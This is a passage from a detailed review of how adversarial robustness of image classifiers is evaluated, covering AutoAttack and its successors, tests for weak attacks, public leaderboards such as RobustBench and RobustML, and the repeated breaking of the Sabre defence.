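| Qin and colleagues | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
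| Chan and colleagues | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

The model in the first row is the only deterministic one whose figure didn't fall. Qin and colleagues had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack, and the two results differ by three images in 10,000.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of these exceptions. Its introduction gives two for AutoAttack and one for AutoAttack+, a version that needs slightly more compute, but the abstract, results section and tables give only one for AutoAttack. The count of two probably dates from an earlier version of the test, because the introduction also mentions five restarts for each white-box attack, which the final design doesn't have.

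On the model of Carmon and colleagues, targeted APGD finds nearly all the adversarial examples. By Melamed's count, FAB and Square Attack then use about 46 million passes on the remaining images and find at most one more. They are included for models on which APGD fails. Across all 49 models, targeted APGD alone brought robust accuracy below the published figure on 45, FAB on 39, APGD with the cross-entropy on 21 and Square Attack on 17, though Square Attack did so on all nine MNIST models. Targeted APGD was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, whereas each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model.

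A few of the comparisons are less precise than they look. Some of the published figures came from a subset of the test images. Croce and Hein also had to retrain some networks from released code, including Chan and colleagues' network, so the 0.26% was measured on a retrained copy. Several research groups didn't reply or couldn't supply a model or code, so the study doesn't include their defences.

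### Where a fixed attack falls short

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence. They don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack, and their own experiments include defences against which it performs poorly.

Croce and Hein had to adapt the test to random defences. They averaged gradients for APGD and left out FAB, because FAB stops on or very near the boundary between two labels, where a small random variation in the model is likely to restore the correct one. They also made Square Attack accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs of the model. With these changes, accuracy fell below the published figure in all nine tests of random defences, and by more than ten points in seven of them.

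Defences with jumps in their output are also hard to evaluate, because neither version of APGD gets a useful gradient. Square Attack was the most effective attack in the standard test of k-Winners-Take-All, which left 20.44% accuracy. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts on a sample of 500 images, accuracy fell to 8.0%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a different network with the same defence to almost zero by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at every step.

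A defence that runs a long procedure on each image can give AutoAttack wrong gradients, and nothing in the resulting figure shows that this has happened. DiffPure's inflated robustness figure came from AutoAttack.

AutoAttack is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) cites the checklist of Carlini and colleagues, including its advice to use adaptive attacks and verify convergence. It measures robustness with AutoAttack on 1,024 images, partly because of its "automatic convergence checks". That phrase overstates what AutoAttack does. APGD monitors its progress to set the step size, but this doesn't establish that a longer run would find no more adversarial examples. On k-Winners-Take-All, a longer run of Square Attack found many more.

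### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues think that no automated tool will ever evaluate defences comprehensively. They argue, in what they call an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem", that for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They also point out that, among the four defences tested in both their study and AutoAttack's, AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. They want researchers to concentrate on adaptive attacks and put any others in an appendix.

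AutoAttack can't be applied directly to detectors, and one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke illustrates how much the attacker has to work out. This defence, a detector by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the class scores shift in an unusual way. PGD tends to produce images on which the model is abnormally confident, while attacks that look for the smallest successful change produce images so close to the decision boundary that noise flips the label. The detector catches both kinds, and AutoAttack's components would probably produce both.

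Tramèr and colleagues altered the input until its scores matched those of a genuine image from another class. When the detector used a single source of noise, it caught 17% of the altered images, compared with a claimed detection rate of 71.4%. After they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, and every altered image fooled the classifier.

The other detector, by Hu and colleagues, includes a similar noise test but also attacks each incoming image, counts the steps needed to change its label, and rejects the image if the count is high. This detector has no simple loss to maximize, so Tramèr and colleagues first made an adversarial image that the model misclassified with high confidence. They then searched along the straight line between that image and the original for a point that passed both tests. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, with no detections. The attack is very simple,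 but designing it required understanding what the detector measures.

Several groups have tried to automate more of the work all the same. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, built a program called AutoAE that chooses the combination of attacks. It repeatedly adds the attack, with a number of steps, that fools the most additional images per step. Suppose that, out of 100 images:

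- attack A fools 60 in 100 steps
- attack B fools 40 in 50 steps, including 35 of A's
- attack C fools 30 in 50 steps, including 10 of B's

AutoAE picks B first, because it fools 0.8 images per step. C would then add 20 new images, or 0.4 per step, and A would add 25, or 0.25 per step. The program therefore picks C next, even though A fools twice as many images by itself. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting combination achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same candidate attacks and total number of steps. The proof covers only the model and images used to build the combination, not other defences.

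They built one combination of attacks for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, then ran them unchanged on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. In all but one case, the new combination did at least as well as earlier ones, and in 29 cases it produced the lowest accuracy yet found for the model. The improvements were tiny, though. Compared with AutoAttack, the ℓ∞ combination lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on each of the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 defences. Accuracy for the top one fell from 66.58% to 66.53%, a difference of five images.

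*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes a method that learns good starting points for each model instead of drawing them at random. It also stops attacking images that seem hard to attack and uses the steps on others. The paper covers 35 CIFAR-10 and 12 CIFAR-100 models and presents the method as more efficient and reliable than AutoAttack. "Adaptive" has a narrower meaning here than for Tramèr and colleagues, since the program adjusts its starting points and steps but nobody designs a new loss for the defence.

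MALT, the attack that Melamed and colleagues proposed, changes how the attacker picks target classes. AutoAttack aims at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10 those are all the wrong classes there are, but ImageNet has 999. A high score doesn't guarantee that a class is easy to reach, because its score may rise slowly as the image changes. In a linear model, the ℓ2 distance to the point where class $i$ overtakes the predicted class $\ell$ is

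$$\frac{z_\ell-z_i}{\|\nabla z_\ell-\nabla z_i\|_2}.$$

MALT estimates the distance to each wrong class by dividing the amount its score trails by the rate at which it gains. A class that trails by 3 and gains at a rate of 3 is at distance 1, so it is nearer than one that trails by 2 and gains at a rate of 1, which is at distance 2. MALT computes this distance for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes and runs targeted APGD on the nine nearest. In two of Melamed and colleagues' examples, AutoAttack failed and MALT succeeded by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

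Melamed and colleagues report that on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on several more. It needs 1,900 passes per image, about a fifth of AutoAttack's 9,727. But they tested it on robust models from RobustBench, whose gradients are usually useful to an attack. MALT has no counterpart to Square Attack, the AutoAttack component that did best against k-Winners-Take-All, so it would be a risky replacement for AutoAttack on an unfamiliar defence.

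These three programs select better among known attacks, starting points or targets, so they mostly lower figures that were already nearly right. None of them would have produced the attacks on the two detectors.

### Planting an adversarial example

Someone who doubts an evaluation can show that its attack was too weak without finding a stronger one. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose modifying the defended model so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist, then running the original attack on it. If the attack can't find that example, its failure against the real defence is very weak evidence of robustness.

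For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the whole network except its last layer.
2. Draw random images well inside the budget, and others exactly at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes that separates the inner images from the edge images without a single mistake. If this is impossible, skip the test image.
4. Run the original attack on the new model, starting from the test image.

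The test image belongs to the inner class, so every edge image is an adversarial example within the budget. The score is the share of test images for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

The day-and-night classifier with rounded brightness is a simple example. The photograph is at 0.58 and the budget is 0.05. Inner images between 0.56 and 0.60 all round to 0.6, and an edge image at 0.53 rounds to 0.5, so a new last layer can separate them. The gradient at 0.58 is still zero, so PGD never moves and fails the test. The repaired attack, which treats the slope of the rounding as 1, goes below 0.55 and passes.

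Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and eleven of the original evaluations failed it. Nine of those eleven defences were already known to be broken. The low scores led the researchers to look more closely at the other two.

The first, by Sarkar and colleagues, scored 0.04. The evaluation code had let the network's batch-normalisation statistics change during the attack, so the model was changing too. Freezing them and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and cut robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The second was a detector, and the original attack on it had ignored the detection step. A new attack scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

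(Detectors need two versions of the test. In one, the attacker must find a planted example that escapes detection, and in the other, one that triggers it. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the first by luck but should fail the second.)

Two faulty evaluations passed the test. For Zhang and Wang's defence, the test was too easy, because random guessing found a planted example more than 75% of the time. Sen and colleagues used a sound attack but gave it the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so on images the model already got wrong, the attack could correct the mistake. The test couldn't reveal this error because the modified model never makes mistakes on the original images.

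The test caught eleven of the thirteen evaluations, and all thirteen turned out to be flawed, so the result measures how often the test catches a flawed evaluation, not how many published evaluations are weak. For comparison, nine of the thirteen improved attacks passed. The four that failed had still broken the defences they targeted, and two of them were components of AutoAttack. Zimmermann and colleagues infer that the four were probably not the best possible attacks.

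The tester can also make the test harder by adding inner images or easier by adding edge images. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack succeeds nearly every time, then checking that random guessing does much worse. A paper that reports only the attack's final score leaves out the comparison with random guessing.

### Signs that an attack has failed

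A planted example can reveal that an attack is weak without revealing why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for the cause by monitoring a gradient attack as it runs. They list six failures, each with a measurable sign:

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | Approximate the gradient of the faulty component |
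| Unreliable gradient | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, over 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random draws |
| Lost success | An earlier image fooled the model, but the final one doesn't | Keep the best image found |
| Stopped too early | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Attack not adaptive | The image fools the simplified model that the attack worked on, but not the full defence | Include every component of the defence in the attack |
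| Dead end | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues recommend checking for the first two signs on a small sample before running the full attack. After the full attack, the evaluator checks for the next three, fixes any problems and repeats the attack on the affected images. If no sign appears and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs it with an unlimited budget. Pintor and colleagues describe the lost success and the dead end as new. Checking for the dead end is similar to the older advice from Carlini and colleagues to raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero.

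Some checks catch failures that others miss. When PGD stalled on the model of Atzmon and colleagues, the "stopped too early" indicator would not have flagged the failure. But the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, which the first check is designed to detect.

Pintor and colleagues used these signs to re-evaluate seven defences and found that monitoring the signs could have prevented the mistakes in the original evaluations. They also examined six robust image classifiers from a widely used benchmark and concluded that the claims for these might be unreliable. Because the signs depend on how the attack searches, not on images, the researchers also tested two malware detectors and a system that recognises spoken keywords.

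The signs apply only to attacks that follow gradients, whereas the planted-example test works with any attack, including Square Attack. But a sign usually comes with a repair, and a program can carry out some repairs, such as keeping the best image found. Pintor and colleagues concede that the last two repairs in the table are hard to automate. Someone still has to work out which components the attack has ignored, or which loss would avoid the dead end, and Tramèr and colleagues said no tool could do this.

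## Public lists and leaderboards of defences

Instead of searching hundreds of citing papers, a reader can consult a public record of results that others have already collected. These records differ mainly in who supplies a defence's robustness figure and who checks it. Five have mattered most for image classifiers.

Mądry's group published two adversarially trained networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and challenged other researchers to attack them. Attackers submit altered test images, which the group can feed to the network. RobustML, started in 2018, lists the claims of many defences next to analyses by outsiders. Carlini keeps a list of every paper on adversarial examples he can find on arXiv. Papers with Code, a website owned by Meta, gathered figures from papers across machine learning into ranked tables. RobustBench's maintainers run their own attacks on the submitted models.

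| Record | Who supplies the figure | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry challenges | Attackers | Mądry's group, using the altered images |
| RobustML | The defence's designers | Anyone who sends in an analysis |
| Carlini's list | Nobody (it has no figures) | Nobody |
| Papers with Code | Designers, or readers of their papers | Nobody in particular |
| RobustBench | The maintainers, using AutoAttack | Anyone with a stronger attack |

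The challenges' figures are very well tested, but they cover only two networks. Croce and colleagues report that in 2021 the best attack on the CIFAR-10 network led the second best by 0.03 percentage points, and the second led the third by 0.04, which are gaps of three and four images out of 10,000. They also worry that researchers have tested on Mądry's networks so often that some attacks now suit those networks better than they suit other networks.

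Carlini's list is useful for finding preprints that a citation index has missed. It had more than 2,000 papers at the end of 2020, according to the RobustBench home page, and more than 3,000 by mid-2021. But a reader still has to open the papers to learn which defences have been broken.

Researchers and readers could add results to Papers with Code without anyone rerunning the model. A defence's claimed figure could therefore stay on the site after an attack had broken the defence, just as ME-Net's 55.1% stayed in the tables of later papers. Meta closed the site in July 2025.

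Smaller lists that copy from a leaderboard can contain other kinds of error. In May 2026, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page listed only three models in its "top 10" for RobustBench's CIFAR-10 test. It dated all three 2026, although the papers came out in 2021 and 2023. Its first-place model was fourth on RobustBench, and its third-place model was twelfth.

Figures can also be unreliable when the organisers run the attack themselves, because the attack may be weak. Chen and Gu built a leaderboard around RayS, an attack that uses only the model's predicted label. According to Croce and colleagues, the leaderboard's figures tended to overestimate robustness, even compared with those the defences' designers had published. NeurIPS hosted two competitions, in 2017 and 2018, but these had deadlines and recorded only the best defences of the time.

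### Why RobustML fell behind

In principle, RobustML is well designed for tracking a claim. Each row gives the dataset, threat model, accuracy without an attack, claimed accuracy under attack and any outside analyses. Both the defence and the analysis must have open code.

RobustML lists each claim in its original terms, so readers can't use it to rank the defences. For example, Papernot and colleagues claimed that an attacker who may change 112 pixels of a handwritten digit, a seventh of the image, succeeds 0.45% of the time. Schott and colleagues claimed 80% accuracy on the same kind of image under ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5.

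A single row can also omit part of what a paper claims. RobustML lists PixelDefend's claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 70%, but Athalye and colleagues compared the 9% accuracy they measured with a claim of 46%. The two claims presumably describe different versions of the defence, so a reader needs to know which version the 9% applies to.

RobustML's list of published defences has 17 rows from 14 papers, none later than 2019. Its list of unpublished defences adds five rows from four more papers. Croce and colleagues explain that RobustML runs no attacks of its own and depends entirely on analyses from the community, which "do not occur often enough". They run a rival leaderboard, but their explanation is plausible, because re-evaluations are scarce and researchers who have already published one gain little by submitting it to RobustML as well.

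A row with no analysis beside it contains only the designers' claim. Lin and colleagues, whose defence is on the unpublished list, claim 88.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. That is nearly 15 points above the highest figure on RobustBench in April 2026.

Across its two lists, RobustML has seven CIFAR-10 defences, and only three of them also appear on RobustBench:

| Defence | Claim on RobustML | RobustBench |
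|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 46% | 44.04% |
| Singh and colleagues | 53.82% (budget 0.03) | 49.12% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Thermometer encoding | 79% | absent, no usable gradient |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 51% (budget 4/255) | absent, random |
| PixelDefend | 70% | absent, searches for a cleaner image |
| Lin and colleagues | 88.41% | absent |

The 4.7-point drop for Singh and colleagues is partly due to the budget, since 0.03 is only 7.65/255. For Mustafa and colleagues, the accuracy without an attack is 90.62% on RobustML and 89.16% on RobustBench, so the two rows may not describe the same weights. But a difference in weights is unlikely to explain a fall from 32% to almost zero.

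### How a model gets onto RobustBench

RobustBench grew out of an existing leaderboard for AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues wanted a checked figure for every entry without waiting for volunteers, so they used AutoAttack as the standard attack and admitted only the kinds of model on which they expected it to work.

A model has to meet three restrictions:

- Its output must in general have a non-zero gradient with respect to the image. Croce and colleagues know of no competitive defence that relies solely on zero gradients.
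- It must always give the same answer for the same image.
- It must not run an optimisation on each image before classifying it.

These rules exclude many broken defences, including ME-Net, Defense-GAN and DiffPure, so a defence missing from RobustBench may still have been tested. The rules also exclude some sound methods, because certain proofs of robustness depend on randomness. Croce and colleagues concede that their restrictions could discourage research on the excluded kinds of defence, but they think reliable evaluation would be impossible without these restrictions.

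As Croce and colleagues describe it in the instructions for contributors, an entry goes through these steps:

1. The designers run RobustBench's program on their model. It measures accuracy with and without AutoAttack and writes both figures to a file.
2. They add the other details, including the robust accuracy that their paper reported, and open a request on the project's GitHub page. The paper must be public, but a preprint is enough.
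3. They share the weights, either publicly or by email with the maintainers alone.
4. The maintainers run AutoAttack on the weights themselves.
5. If another attack does better, anyone can submit its result. The table shows the lowest figure in a separate "best known" column and ranks the models by it.

As an exception to the third step, the maintainers may temporarily add a model based on the designers' own AutoAttack result, mark it as unverified, and remove it later if the weights never arrive. Public weights let outsiders repeat the check. A reader can download a model with two lines of code and attack it with any library. In 2021, though, the public collection had only 39 of the 63 models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table.

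The file from the first step includes the originally reported accuracy, for which the website's table has no column. For a 2020 network by Rice and colleagues, it lists a reported accuracy of 58% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.42%. Readers can use these files to see how far published claims have fallen.

AutoAttack also shows a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished, which means more than 20 extra successes on 10,000 images. The idea came from the k-Winners-Take-All defence, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, which reduced accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. The originally reported accuracy was 52.4%.

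### Reading the CIFAR-10 table

In April 2026, RobustBench's table for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had 99 rows, the last of them an ordinary network with no defence. These eight are worth a closer look:

| Rank | Model | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
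| 11 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| 16 | The same network with a neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| 92 | A certified network | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |
| 94 | k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| 98 | ClusTR | 91.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 99 | No defence | 94.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The leading network, from 2024, is large and was trained with 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set. The MeanSparse version would lead by 1.57 points if the ranking used AutoAttack alone, but the attack with an approximated gradient lowers its score enough to lose first place.

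The neural-ODE defence's accuracy fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%. A neural ODE computes part of its output by solving a differential equation, which makes gradients harder to obtain. The original figure would have put the defence first by almost five points when it came out in 2021. But it was built on the network of Rebuffi and colleagues, so an attacker could run APGD on that network and reuse the resulting images against the defence. Adding these transferred images to AutoAttack produced the lower figure, so the added component seems to have made the network slightly less robust. The success of the transferred images also suggests that the defence masks gradients.

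Four defences kept less than 2% accuracy under attack. ClusTR kept none, manifold regularisation kept 1.35%, and the networks of Mustafa and colleagues and of Chan and colleagues each kept less than 0.3%. The last two had appeared at ICCV and ICLR, both leading conferences, and the other two are preprints. ClusTR also reduced ordinary accuracy by nearly four percentage points compared with the undefended network.

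The certified network in 92nd place has the most certain figure in the table. It provably resists every allowed change on 32.24% of the images, and it still classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy must lie within a range of 0.4 points.

Only 16 of the 99 rows have a best known figure below the AutoAttack figure. For twelve of these, the lower figure comes from an extra or different attack reported in the defence's original paper. The reductions are at most 0.13 points in eleven cases and 0.37 in the other. For the remaining four, k-Winners-Take-All, the neural ODE and the two MeanSparse models, additional attacks lowered the figure by between 2 and 11 points. So RobustBench has also received few independent attacks, but it has a reasonable figure for the other models because the maintainers run AutoAttack on them anyway.

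These 16 rows give a rough guide to how far AutoAttack can be trusted. The extra attacks hardly changed the figures for plain adversarially trained networks. All the large corrections were for models with an unusual component inside the network.

The warning flag is set for only some of these. k-Winners-Take-All and the neural ODE have it, but neither MeanSparse model does, although AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of one of them by more than three points. Another 32 rows, including the one for Mądry and colleagues, have "unknown" in the flag column. A model without a warning may therefore still have an inflated figure.

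The "best known" figure also depends on someone submitting the result and on the maintainers keeping it. At the end of 2020, the table gave Qin and colleagues' own figure of 52.81% for their network, but the current table has AutoAttack's 52.84% in both columns. It still lists the network of Rebuffi and colleagues at 66.56%, although Liu and colleagues had apparently lowered it to 66.53%. These differences are tiny, but anyone who needs the lowest published figure for a model still has to check the literature.

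### Is the board up to date?

The ℓ∞ table grew from 46 rows at the end of 2020 to 99 in April 2026, and its top figure rose from 65.87% to 73.71%. No entry comes from a paper later than 2024.

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to RobustBench's code to 31 March 2025 and its last package release to 11 April 2025. Those records end in early September 2025, and the maintainers may have updated the project since. The ten leading models were the same in April 2026 as in the project's documentation in summer 2025.

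There are two possible explanations. Researchers may not have produced anything better than 73.71% that meets the restrictions, or they may have stopped submitting. The table can't distinguish between these, so a paper from 2025 or 2026 that claims a record needs a separate search. The 74% that a 2026 paper gave as the best CIFAR-10 result agrees with the table's leader, which is weak evidence for the first explanation. (It may simply come from the same table.)

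RobustBench costs very little to keep online. In 2021 the maintainers estimated storage at two dollars a month and used free hosting for the website and code. The leaderboard mainly needs researchers' time and the universities' computers. A single AutoAttack run on a medium-sized network took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor, and the networks now at the top of the leaderboard are much larger.

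### What the ranks compare

A higher rank doesn't necessarily mean a better training method. Gowal and colleagues' 2020 paper has two entries for the same network architecture, one trained with extra photographs and one without. The first ranks 13th with 65.87% accuracy under attack and the second ranks 47th with 57.14%, so most of the gap is due to the extra data.

Network size matters almost as much. In a 2021 paper, Gowal and colleagues trained three networks with the same 100 million synthetic images. The largest keeps 66.10% accuracy under attack, the medium one 63.38% and the smallest 58.50%. A fair comparison of two training methods uses entries with the same architecture and similar data, both of which the table lists.

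The extra-data column can also be misread, because it seems to cover only additional real photographs. The leading model is listed as having no extra data even though it used 300 million synthetic images. Those images are mentioned in a note under the paper's title.

Many of the gaps between ranks are very small. The 20 models from 38th to 57th place all lie between 56.14% and 58.09%, so a difference of one percentage point can move a model by about ten places. Chance in the attack explains little of these differences. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on four models, and the standard deviation never exceeded 0.018 points, or about two images in 10,000. But the board usually tests one set of weights per method, and training the same network again could change its score by more than the gap to the next rank.

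Software differences can also affect results. For ImageNet, RobustBench uses a fixed random sample of 5,000 images. Croce and colleagues found that changing the version of the PyTorch libraries altered a model's ordinary accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images, so they now keep the versions fixed. On a related leaderboard for images with natural corruptions such as noise, they had been resizing and cropping images that were already the right size. When they corrected this in May 2022, the top two models swapped places.

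Using the same known attack for every entry creates another problem. A designer who tries 20 versions of a defence and keeps the one with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack will tend, even without intending to cheat, to choose a version on which AutoAttack works badly. Croce and colleagues invite adaptive attacks partly to guard against this, and they promise to replace AutoAttack if another standard attack proves consistently better with similar compute. The MeanSparse and neural-ODE entries show how much AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, though they don't establish that anyone tuned those defences to it.

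### Does a high rank mean anything outside the benchmark?

RobustBench's main tables each use one norm and one budget. MultiRobustBench, a separate leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, including colour changes and small distortions of shape, at 20 strengths each. It has one ranking for average performance and another for worst-case performance.

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 changes images so heavily that a simple detector would detect nearly all the altered images, and that the benchmark is therefore a poor guide to practical attacks. They also argue that results on images as small as those in CIFAR-10 don't carry over to larger ones.

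To test this, Lorenz and colleagues trained classifiers without any defence, attacked them in six ways and passed the images to a detector. The detector uses a Fourier transform to break an image down into coarse and fine patterns, then a standard learning method to classify the mixture as natural or not. One version works on the image itself, and another works on the classifier's internal features. They then multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its images that the detector missed. An attack that always fools the classifier but has half of its images detected would score 50%.

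| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success without detector | Success with detector (image) | Success with detector (features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% | 47.00% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% | 42.67% | 40.67% |

DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack search for the smallest change that works, and the detector did little better than guessing on either. AutoAttack's images also became easier to detect at larger sizes. On ImageNet, the image-based detector missed 11.00% of them at 32 by 32 pixels and 4.33% at 64 by 64. Reducing the budget didn't remove the problem. In a 2024 revision, Lorenz and colleagues added that human observers could spot AutoAttack's images too.

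However, the measure ignores false alarms. A detector that rejected every image would reduce every attack's success to zero. Lorenz and colleagues also report F1 scores, which readers can use to estimate the false alarms. For AutoAttack on the smallest ImageNet pictures, the image-based detector had an F1 score of 79.82. If the test used equal numbers of genuine and altered images, the detector rejected about 34% of the genuine ones, which few applications could tolerate. The version that examines internal features scored 99.67.

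The choice of classifier weakens the argument more. A tiny alteration is enough to fool an undefended network, so an attack that searches for the smallest change barely alters the image. Fooling one of the leading networks on RobustBench usually takes a much larger change, which might be as easy to detect as AutoAttack's. Lorenz and colleagues didn't test any adversarially trained network, so their results don't show whether these larger changes are as easy to detect.

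The attacks in the experiment also weren't designed to evade the detector, although Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study had shown how much that matters. RobustBench doesn't measure how detectable an attack is. If AutoAttack finds an easily detected adversarial example within the budget, the model has still failed on that image under the stated threat model.

Croce and colleagues partly agree with the criticism about practical use, warning in their paper that a good result on the benchmark doesn't guarantee safety in deployment. They consider changes limited by a norm realistic when an attacker can feed a digital image straight into the system, but attacks on cameras and physical objects are usually much more complicated. In defence of the benchmark, they found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on three related datasets. The images in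 those datasets are as small as CIFAR-10's, though, so the finding doesn't address the objection about image size.

RobustBench's documentation also contains an experiment in which the ranking would mislead someone choosing a model for foggy conditions. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images covered in heavy artificial fog, with no attacker involved. The undefended network, which ranked last, classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks from the leaderboard classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average over the full set of corruptions.

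## Rerunning the authors' own code

RobustBench can test a defence only if somebody supplies working weights. To retest most other defences, researchers have to start from the designers' released code, much of which no longer runs. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) give the best available count in *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can break published defences. They wanted to include as many working defences as they could find.

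| Filter | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Posted to arXiv over ten years | 612,495 |
| Probably about adversarial examples | just over 10,000 |
| Possibly proposing a defence | 1,652 |
| Certainly a defence, with public code, and different from the others | 211 |
| Ran after a few hours of work | 46 |

A simple statistical classifier did the first sorting, and the language model GPT-4o did the second. Carlini and colleagues kept the second filter lenient to miss few defences, so some of the 1,652 papers don't propose one. They then dropped papers that didn't link to code and sorted the rest by hand, also removing near-duplicates. Dozens of papers vary the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues in ways that matter for training a network but not for attacking it, so the benchmark needed only a few of them.

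Most of the remaining code failed to run. It usually depended on old libraries, such as TensorFlow 0.11, or lacked instructions for installing the libraries or training a model. The 46 papers left had 51 implementations between them, because some papers propose several defences and outsiders had reimplemented others.

Carlini and colleagues stress that they aren't calling the other 165 papers wrong. In many cases they couldn't set up a suitable Python environment. A defence can be sound and still need a library version that is no longer easy to install.

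The 46 out of 211 comes to about 22%, but this isn't a reproduction rate for the whole field. The 211 exclude every paper without code, so a re-tester could run a smaller share of all defence papers. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many papers they dropped for lack of code, so we can't tell how much smaller. Leaving out most variants of adversarial training probably lowered the percentage, since an ordinary network should be easier to run than one with unusual components. Some of the code that failed might also have run with more time or more help from the designers. And the benchmark needed only code that loads a model and classifies images, which is much less demanding than reproducing the published robustness figure.

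### Sabre

Code that runs can still reproduce a mistake along with the result. The best-documented example is Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras that IEEE S&P accepted in 2024. Sabre, which used ME-Net as a baseline, filters noise out of an image and then classifies the image with an adversarially trained network. Diallo and Patras claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

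A careful reader could have spotted trouble without opening the code. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points to a claim of over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image solid grey and so limits any classifier to about 10%. On recorded speech commands, Sabre's reported accuracy rose from 83.57% with no attack to 91.21% after a single gradient step and 95.68% after 20 steps of PGD, although a working attack should not raise accuracy.

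(Carlini also gave GPT-4 the 2019 evaluation checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and it identified both problems. He had told it which figure or passage to look at, though, which made the task a good deal easier.)

The cause was one line in the evaluation code, which discarded the usable gradient of Sabre's filter and treated the filter's slope as 1. The same substitution made the attack work on the day-and-night classifier, where the true gradient was zero, but for Sabre it replaced a good gradient with a poor one. Carlini removed the substitution and reran the original attack, which brought MNIST accuracy below 5% at a budget of 0.3. With 100 steps instead of seven, accuracy fell to 0%. It also fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

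Diallo and Patras acknowledged this result and changed the defence. They did so three times, and Carlini broke each new version by changing the attack very slightly:

| Release | Change to the defence | Change to the attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | Use the filter's real gradient | 0% |
| Second | Round the pixel values | Treat the rounding's slope as 1 | 0% |
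| Third (May 2024) | Round the inputs to the denoising network | Skip the rounding during the attack | 0% |
| Fourth (June 2024) | Remove all rounding | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

The rounding in the second release doesn't appear in the published paper. The designers told Carlini that they had always intended it as part of Sabre and had left it out because it wasn't an important detail. They had written their own rounding function to preserve a gradient. For a scaled pixel value $u$ and a positive constant $c$, it computes

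$$r(u)=\lfloor u\rfloor-cu+b,$$

where $b$ is 1 when $(1+c)u-\lfloor u\rfloor$ is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Between jumps, the slope of this function is $-c$. Raising a pixel value far enough makes the output jump up, but the gradient always points down, so PGD moved away from the adversarial examples.

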